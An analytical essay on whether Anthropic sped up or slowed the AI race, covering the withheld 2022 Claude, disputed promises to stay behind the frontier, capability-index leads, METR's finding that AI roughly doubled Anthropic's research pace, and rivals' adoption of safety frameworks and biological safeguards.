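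A speed limit that binds every lab does far more than anything one company can do alone. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and five other companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Adding a third lab could still be justified if it made a binding speed limit more likely. If two labs would never have accepted a limit, the third would have to raise the chance of one by about 32 percentage points to offset the risk it adds. If the third lab's distrust of the others makes agreement less likely, as Zarkesh believes, it adds risk in that way too.

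## The Claude held back in 2022 and the release of ChatGPT

In Gan's model, a lab that holds back a little may lead its rivals to slow down or speed up, depending on how much money is at stake. In 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT came out but kept it private. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that many people in the AI risk community took this as a sign that the company would put safety before money. But people familiar with OpenAI's plans say that rumours about the chatbot led Sam Altman to rush ChatGPT out. If they are right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot helped start the race the company was trying to avoid.

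### Two chatbots in one year

Published accounts differ on when Anthropic trained the first Claude. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version in spring 2022. Perrigo writes that training finished in the summer and that Dario Amodei decided not to release the chatbot about three months before ChatGPT came out, which would be around the end of August. Both could be right, because a company usually goes on training a chatbot after the first version works. But if the earlier date is used, Anthropic had held Claude back for six months or more when ChatGPT appeared, rather than about three.

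According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI had started work on its own chatbot in early 2022. Its researchers wanted to use reinforcement learning to make their language model do what people asked. Conversation suited this because a user's replies constantly show whether the last answer was good. The first testers were lukewarm because they did not know what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data.

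| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | | Starts building a chatbot |
| Spring 2022 | Trains the first version of Claude | |
| Summer 2022 | Decides not to release Claude | |
| Autumn 2022 | Continues testing Claude internally | Shelves its chatbot in favour of expert versions |
| Mid-November 2022 | | Hears rumours of Anthropic's chatbot |
| 30 November 2022 | | Releases ChatGPT |
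| March 2023 | Releases Claude | Releases GPT-4, a stronger model |

### The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic explained the decision in March 2023, in a document on its core safety views. It said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research rather than release it, and gave this as an example of being "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Elsewhere, Anthropic warned that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but the document did not give fear of starting a race as a reason for holding Claude back.

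Perrigo wrote in 2024 that Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 mainly because Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

In February 2026, Amodei told the story with more confidence. According to NDTV, he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release Claude once another company had started one. He thought the world had probably gained a few months, and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" for Anthropic.

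The emphasis has clearly changed. In 2023 Anthropic wrote about research and careful demonstrations, and since then Amodei has talked about an arms race and a sacrifice. But he probably did not make up the later version, because a company that avoids showing its rivals what is possible is already trying not to speed them up. The paper Helen Toner co-wrote in October 2023 also said that Anthropic had waited to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype". The two explanations of the eventual release are also compatible, since ChatGPT both started the race and narrowed the gap.

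A more serious weakness is that all these explanations came after ChatGPT's release, when people knew that a chatbot could set off a race and make a fortune. A memo from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence of what Amodei feared at the time.

### Whether Claude prompted the launch of ChatGPT

Within weeks of the launch, Greg Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had released ChatGPT almost as a last resort after the expert chatbots ran into trouble, and that he had not known whether it would work. He told Forbes much the same. According to the Forbes report, quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn and changed their minds in November. By then the expert versions had failed to catch on inside the company, and Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, had set off a wave of excitement about AI.

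Reuters reported in June 2026 that Altman told employees to fast-track a chatbot as soon as OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on one, according to four people familiar with the matter. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to Daily Sabah's version of the report. Inside Retail's version adds that some employees had been working on a "super-assistant" while John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI's leaders had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, with GPT-4.

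The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published three years after the launch, also describes a rush. It reports that Altman pushed ahead despite staff concerns about readiness, partly to beat competitors and partly to see how people would use the product.

OpenAI's account and the Reuters account are fairly consistent. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI had a general chatbot available, and the rumour explains why it released that chatbot in November rather than in March. Reuters had a reasonable number of sources, four, but they were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were bitter rivals preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's leaders also had an obvious reason to describe the launch as an experiment rather than a response to a competitor.

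The way OpenAI launched ChatGPT is weaker evidence of panic than it seems, because a company that thought it was releasing a minor research demo might have behaved the same way. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from the Atlantic's November 2023 report that Willison (2023) quotes. Toner testified that OpenAI's board found out from social media, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million in five days.

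An email from Altman to the board on 1 October 2022 shows he was already thinking about how releases affect competitors. In the passage Willison quotes, he wrote that releasing a model tends to discourage rivals from releasing equally strong ones and makes it harder for newcomers to find investors. The email makes the Reuters account easier to believe, but it cannot show why he launched ChatGPT, because he wrote it six weeks before the reported rumour and may have been discussing a different model.

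A stronger version of the rumour, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, is less likely to be true. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's 2023 document gave it about a 30% chance. But if Kahn's dates are right, OpenAI's team had already started by the time Anthropic trained the first version of Claude. The rumour could have affected when OpenAI released a chatbot, but it probably wasn't the reason OpenAI built one.

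### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two prisoners, held separately, must each either betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Amodei told Perrigo that AI companies face the same problem, because the market rewards those that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly.

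Suppose two companies each have a chatbot. The numbers below are made up, and show how well one company does in each case:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases | 5 | 1 |

Each company does better by releasing, whether its rival holds back (5 against 3) or releases (1 against 0). Both therefore release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

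The prisoner's dilemma explains why Anthropic lost out by waiting, but it does not quite describe what happened. In the standard version, neither prisoner knows what the other has chosen. OpenAI apparently knew that Anthropic had a chatbot, but may not have known that Anthropic had decided to hold it back. This partial knowledge was misleading, because a company with a finished chatbot looks much like one that is about to release it. Anthropic's restraint could therefore alarm OpenAI as much as a planned launch.

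Telling OpenAI about the decision would have helped only if the payoffs were different from those in the table. With those payoffs, OpenAI should release even if it is certain that Anthropic will not. But suppose releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a race would be bad for the company that started it. Each company then prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and releases only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Altman's reported rush is consistent with both games, since he might have wanted the lead or only feared that Anthropic would take it. However, OpenAI was considering a launch in March 2023 before it heard the rumour, so a reassuring message might have delayed the release by only a few months.

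Sending that message would also have been risky. Anthropic could not have promised to hold back a powerful chatbot without revealing that it had one, and rivals learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion ranked the options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, letting competitors find out about it, showing it off in public, and releasing it. Anthropic ended up in the middle of the list. It could hardly have counted on complete secrecy, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

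Amodei wants to resolve the dilemma by changing the rewards "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". Customers, recruits or regulators would have to make releasing alone worth less than 3 in the table. Instead, OpenAI was rewarded for releasing ChatGPT in 2022. Less than two months later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in the company.

### How much time the delay gained

Amodei's estimate of a few months is reasonable if Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, since releasing it at the end of August 2022 would then have started the race three months earlier. If the spring version was already good enough to release, holding it back delayed the race for longer. Waiting from December until March gave Anthropic more time to test Claude but could no longer prevent a race. A company that only promises not to go first can delay a race only until a rival does.

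This calculation takes Claude's existence as given. If Anthropic had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have kept to its idea of launching ChatGPT in March 2023, about three and a half months later than it did. On these assumptions, building Claude took away about as much time as holding it back saved.

Amodei probably delayed the race by holding Claude back instead of releasing it. This is a fair comparison for judging his decision, because he already had the chatbot when he made it. The founding of Anthropic has to be compared with a world in which its chatbot did not exist, and by that comparison the whole episode may not have delayed the race at all. This second estimate is much less certain, because OpenAI had only considered the March date, and the excitement over Stable Diffusion might have led it to launch sooner anyway.

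The months Anthropic gained were also less useful than they might have been, because hardly anyone knew it had delayed a release. Anthropic could use the time for safety research, but Google reportedly declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT came out, and governments had no particular reason to prepare for a product they had never heard of.

Once the race began, it also changed OpenAI. Karen Hao, who had interviewed current and former employees for the Atlantic's 2023 report, described the change in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). Employees who wanted to sell products saw ChatGPT as proof of how much they could sell and pushed for more launches. Those who feared catastrophic risk saw millions of people using the chatbot in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and became more convinced that OpenAI should slow down. Hao thinks this split led to the board's attempt to remove Altman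 a year later. If so, the three extra months also delayed this conflict, which OpenAI's more cautious staff later lost.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay. Both judgments rely on hindsight. OpenAI's own employees did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit, and Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. In the summer of 2022, Amodei knew that Claude might bring Anthropic fame and money, but he can't have known how much he was giving up.

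Anthropic, which had about fifty employees, might not have been able to handle that much success anyway. Altman said each exchange with ChatGPT cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, which Kahn estimated probably came to many millions of dollars a month. OpenAI had Microsoft to supply the chips. Anthropic got a comparable partner on 3 February 2023, when Google announced a deal to give Anthropic $300 million and cloud computing for about 10% of the company, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*.

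Anthropic made that deal before it had released Claude to the public. ChatGPT had just threatened Google's search business, which gave Google a good reason to back one of OpenAI's competitors. So although ChatGPT's launch gave OpenAI the consumer market, it probably also made it easier for Anthropic to raise money. Delaying Claude was a real sacrifice, but it did not put the company's survival at risk.

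### The case for releasing Claude earlier

Amodei's doubts about the decision are understandable, because an earlier release might have done some good. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023 Amodei warned US senators about AI that could cause large-scale destruction, and he would have found it harder to get their attention if voters had never used a chatbot. If people have to see powerful AI before they take it seriously, they should see it early, while it is still fairly weak. It would also have been better if they had first seen it from a company that would be frank about its faults.

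Anthropic's own theory of the race to the top supports this argument. Amodei believes that a careful company has more influence when it is ahead. In 2022 he could have taken the lead with the public, but he ceded it to OpenAI, which he had left because he did not trust its leaders. OpenAI then showed the rest of the industry that a hasty launch could succeed.

But Claude would have had less testing in August 2022 than by the following March, so an earlier release would not obviously have been more careful. Anthropic also might not have stayed ahead for long. OpenAI already had a chatbot and was working on GPT-4, and it would presumably have hurried to answer a public launch at least as much as it did a rumour. The political benefit would have been modest too, since regulators would have taken notice only about three months sooner, and the race would also have started that much sooner.

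Anthropic could instead have shown Claude privately to officials. That might have warned the people who most needed it without setting off a public craze, provided OpenAI did not hear about the demonstration.

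## From staying behind the frontier to leading it

When Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, it acted much as Dario Amodei had reportedly told people it would. Several of them understood him to mean that Anthropic would build models as strong as anyone's but would not release them first. But since 2024, Anthropic has repeatedly released the strongest model in the world. Critics say this broke a promise, while some Anthropic employees say nobody made such a promise.

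### What Anthropic wrote and what people say they heard

None of the documents that critics cite contains a promise to stay behind the frontier. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and studying models too weak to matter. A company could accept this trade-off and still release the strongest model available, if it thought its research or finances required it.

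Critics also quote someone speaking for Anthropic in its early years, who said that it should not be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations', and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This sounds more like a policy, but it is about the size of models and leaves open who should release first.

However, the investor pitch that leaked in April 2023 described a plan to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest in existence, which meant going well beyond the state of the art rather than staying close to it. Anthropic might still have meant to keep such a model private, but investors who had helped pay a billion dollars for it would presumably have expected Anthropic to sell it.

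The evidence for a promise therefore comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had committed itself to not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would spend heavily on training models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research, but would give outsiders access only to second-best models, releasing stronger ones only to catch up with other companies. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was much weaker than GPT-4, though it could take in longer texts. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, had formed the same impression, and that Anthropic's leaders had also told this to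 prospective employees.

Some Anthropic employees told a LessWrong participant at a social event that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, although a couple of years earlier it might have been something the company was generally trying to do. One employee, who joined in 2023 after a long time in the AI risk community, had hardly heard of the promise before Claude 3 came out. When another participant replied that a different employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022, the two discussed it privately and still disagreed. The employee who joined in 2023 thought people at Anthropic had talked about timing releases carefully, but that these were "just general thoughts about strategy".

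Amodei probably described something like this policy, because Moskovitz and Gwern spoke to him separately and gave similar accounts. The accounts are not fully independent, since Gwern wrote his after Moskovitz's was public. It is harder to tell whether Amodei promised to keep to the policy. Anthropic was holding Claude back in October 2022, so he could have been describing what the company was doing at the time, and his listeners could have mistaken this for a commitment. Emails or notes from the investment talks would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

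A LessWrong participant listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying. The participant argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because someone raising large sums to build a dangerous technology should make sure that a major investor understands the plan. This seems right even if the plan was only a strategy. Anthropic was free to change its strategy, but it could have told the people relying on it.

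### The dispute over Claude 3 Opus

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier. Many people in the AI risk community thought the release was bad for "race dynamics". One member defended the release, complaining that the phrase lumped several mechanisms together.

One of these mechanisms is haste. Suppose Claude 3 led OpenAI to release its next model three months earlier. OpenAI would have had to cut safety testing or product testing, because it needed the full training time to make a model better than Claude 3. The defender did not expect a hastily tested GPT-5 to be catastrophic but worried about the precedent for later, more dangerous models. An embarrassing failure might also have made OpenAI test the following model more thoroughly.

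OpenAI might also have moved chips and researchers from safety to capabilities. The defender thought this would be hard to do quickly, and that outsiders would have heard if OpenAI had taken back the computing power it had promised to the Superalignment team. This was the weakest part of the defence. Claude 3 did not cause the team's shortage of chips, which had existed from the beginning. But outsiders learned of the shortage only after OpenAI had disbanded the team, so they could not have ruled out a move like this.

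Rivals might also have learned from Claude 3 itself. They could probe it through its paid interface, hear about its methods from Anthropic's staff, or make a good guess once they knew something was possible. The defender estimated that this would make advanced AI arrive three months sooner at worst. Google had already published results for Gemini Ultra, so only what Claude 3 added to them should count against Anthropic.

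The defender concluded that Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model any sooner, partly because it was not very far ahead. But if Anthropic released a much stronger model, as good as the one OpenAI was planning for January 2025, OpenAI might put far more of its future resources into capabilities and try to hire Anthropic's researchers. So this defense becomes less persuasive as Anthropic's models improve. It also does not address the complaint about the promise, since a company can break its word without doing much harm.

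### How long Anthropic's models held the lead

One way to estimate how far Anthropic pushed the frontier is to remove its models from the record and see how soon another company would have reached the same level. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is useful for this because it combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The table lists Anthropic models that set a new record on the index and the first model from another company to equal or beat each one. The intervals between their releases are an independent calculation from release dates, and Epoch has not published them as an estimate of Anthropic's effect.

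| Anthropic's model | Date | Rival that caught up | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | o1-preview | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | at most 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 8 |

OpenAI made all five rival models. These gaps fit well with Amodei's remark, reported by WPXI, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

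The intervals are approximate. The date for Claude 3 Opus is a few days before its public release, so that gap should be slightly shorter. The gap after Fable 5 might be much shorter, because the table omits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Sol scored 162, only four points below GPT-6 Astra. If Sol matched Fable 5, Anthropic's lead ended when Sol came out.

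Epoch also revises the scores. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but it has 169 in the edition of the index described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That edition uses a new Bayesian method, which estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. The new method moved scores by only about one point on average, but one point can decide who holds a record when two models are close. Fable 5.2 set its record of 174 by a clearer margin of five points. The last row is a tie because Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable on the index.

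The gaps add up to at most 218 days. That total measures how long the best public model was better than it would have been without Claude, not how much sooner AI advanced because of Anthropic. Once GPT-4 Turbo passed Claude 3 Opus, the best public model was no better than it would have been if Opus had never existed, and the next gap started from zero.

The calculation assumes that OpenAI would have released the same models on the same days without Anthropic. If competition from Claude made OpenAI release GPT-4 Turbo and its successors sooner, the table understates Anthropic's effect. But Anthropic may also have taken researchers, chips and customers that OpenAI would otherwise have had. If OpenAI would have reached these scores sooner with them, the table overstates the effect.

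The calculation also leaves out the periods when Anthropic was second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these can be the dangerous ones, because the leader's safety depends on how close the next company is. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was only two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a larger lead over the next company. Anthropic's founders and critics have disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI would have used a larger lead for safety.

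A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. Fable 5.1 still led Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164, so Anthropic's lead there lasted longer than its lead on the overall index. A lead in software engineering matters more than one in most other fields because AI companies use coding models to build their next models. Some real capabilities also barely affect the index. No Anthropic model set a record on this list between September 2024 and February 2026, even though the browser-operating agent that the essayist complained about was released in that period.

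### Signs of pressure on rivals

If Claude made rivals move faster, their releases and spending should show some sign of it. The most plausible place to look is coding agents, programs that can write, run and correct code over many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic released its own, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June. The dates suggest imitation, but OpenAI had been working on models for code since before Claude existed. Without evidence from inside OpenAI or Google, the dates don't establish that Claude Code prompted either product.

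OpenAI's change of focus is a little more informative. In May 2026, when Anthropic had passed it in valuation, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was turning towards business customers after focusing more on consumers. It had set up the OpenAI Deployment Company to place engineers inside businesses and build AI systems for them. Much of Anthropic's growth came from business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later presented the new models as "a new standard for professional work". But a company can change its customers without developing AI any faster. OpenAI was also reportedly considering a stock market listing, which gave it its own reason to seek paying business customers.

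OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 was openly competitive. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks, so the two scores are not quite comparable. OpenAI also charged 20% less than it had for the previous Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was still ahead on that index, but that OpenAI's models offered most of the best combinations of performance and price.

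But nobody can train a frontier model in eight days, so Fable 5.2 cannot be the reason GPT-6.2 exists, though it could have affected the launch date, price and advertising. The same is true of the record-setting models that Anthropic and OpenAI both released on 5 February 2026. Companies that time their announcements against each other may also be rushing their testing, but a shared release date doesn't show that they are. By June 2026 each company was releasing new models every four to six weeks. A race would produce that pace, but so would AI tools that made models quicker to develop.

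The figures for computing power give little support to the idea that Anthropic set off a new wave of spending. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth was therefore fastest in the year after ChatGPT came out and slower in the years when Claude reached the frontier. But manufacturers can expand only so quickly, so companies may have wanted more chips than they could get.

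Anthropic does, however, appear to have brought at least some new revenue into the industry, and companies use revenue to buy more computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd attributes this acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total. The total would not have sped up like this if Anthropic had mainly taken customers from OpenAI, though OpenAI might have won many of these customers if Anthropic had not existed.

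The public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic influenced what OpenAI sold and when OpenAI announced its products. The evidence that Anthropic sped up OpenAI's underlying research is much weaker, and the best evidence on research speed concerns Anthropic itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's research

The ECI covers models that outsiders can test, but AI companies also use models they have not released. Staff from METR, the independent testing organisation, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI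 use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

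The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that were not yet public.

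The estimate also depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first would be a reason to doubt the doubling.

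METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Claude was mostly helping human researchers and rarely did important work entirely by itself, though Anthropic's staff described signs that this might soon change.

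Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. Suppose, for example, that a project spends half its time on work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project now takes 1/24 + 1/2 of the original time, or about 54%, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals can therefore be consistent with a doubling for the company.

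Anthropic's own measures have the same weakness to different degrees. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. It also estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027. That result depends on a few months of growth continuing, and leading work under supervision is still far from doing it unaided.

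METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey about how staff used the models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions.

METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of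 the private figures. Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the speed-up was to two.

The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links what its models can do to the safeguards they need, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed by the time of the November assessment.

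METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further just before the review, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Epoch's tests give some reason for caution about messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

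Anthropic may not be pulling away from its rivals, even if its research has doubled in speed. METR studied only one company, and OpenAI's model matched Fable 5.2 in about a week, so OpenAI may be accelerating at a similar rate. But the finding weakens the earlier argument that Anthropic's leads are temporary, which assumes that a lead only puts a better model on the market for a while. If the better model also helps Anthropic build the next one sooner, the lead can carry over to that model and grow. METR saw no clear shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would stop this within a year, though it was not confident about that.

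Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is consistent with Anthropic's old practice of keeping its capabilities research to itself, but rivals still learn the result. They now know that a competitor has probably doubled its pace largely by using AI. That may lead them to put more effort into automating their own research, much as OpenAI reportedly hurried in 2022 after hearing only that Anthropic had a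 chatbot.

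## Whether rivals adopted safer practices because of Anthropic

If Claude has made rivals hurry, Anthropic's defenders need evidence that the company's example has also made those rivals more careful. Other frontier companies now share several safety practices that Anthropic adopted early. This could be a result of the race to the top, but the same researchers, governments and alarming test results have influenced all of these companies. In judging each case, it helps to know who moved first, what the follower said at the time, what else could have caused the change, and whether the follower then behaved differently or only published a document.

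### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind and notes that other leading companies followed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve had one by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison of the frameworks.

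OpenAI knew about the idea when it wrote its version. In October 2023 it told the British government that it was preparing a "risk-informed development policy". It explained that it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model can become much more capable without becoming larger.

But ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea before Anthropic adopted it. The group was urging companies to take it up, and Anthropic thanked it in its first policy. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023, and "responsible capability scaling" was the first practice on its list. Google DeepMind later used that phrase when it explained what had informed its framework. The companies in Seoul were making promises to governments, and some had shown little interest in Anthropic's example before then.

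Anthropic made adoption easier by showing that a company selling models could publish such a policy without driving away investors. ARC Evals and the British government were both pressing for one, so OpenAI would probably have written something similar within a year or so anyway. The credit Anthropic deserves is therefore for getting these policies adopted sooner and for working out details that others could borrow.

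The frameworks have changed what companies do, up to a point. Before major releases, the leading companies now test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and they publish at least some of the results. But each company still decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

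Critics can fairly say this clause accepts a race to the bottom in advance, though its conditions make it milder than that suggests. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because its own policy already contained a similar clause. Companies may copy each other's escape clauses as readily as their safeguards, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

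### Biological safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* reports that Anthropic described the protections as a precaution and had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. According to Obsolete, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic's modelling suggested the model might help someone try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

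Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards. The company too called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The order and the wording suggest imitation, but eight weeks is a short time to build and test safeguards of this kind, and OpenAI had been warning since February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It is more likely that both companies were approaching the same danger at about the same time and had already written policies for handling it. Anthropic's decision may still have affected how much proof OpenAI required before acting, because waiting for certainty would have been embarrassing once Anthropic had acted without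 it. No public document from inside OpenAI shows that anyone there reasoned this way.

Practice did change in this case. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI has since had American and British government testers try to break its protections against biological misuse. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei counts Anthropic's own biological safeguards among the choices that have cost it a lot commercially, and adds that Anthropic has blocked what may have been attempts to use its models for bioweapons. That both competitors accept this sort of cost is a much better sign than similar published policies would be, even if neither copied the other.

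### Published rules for model behaviour

Anthropic published Claude's first constitution in May 2023, and a year later OpenAI published its Model Spec, a longer statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic may not have been first, though. In February 2023, OpenAI had released part of the instructions it gave its human raters, and DeepMind had published the rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow in 2022.

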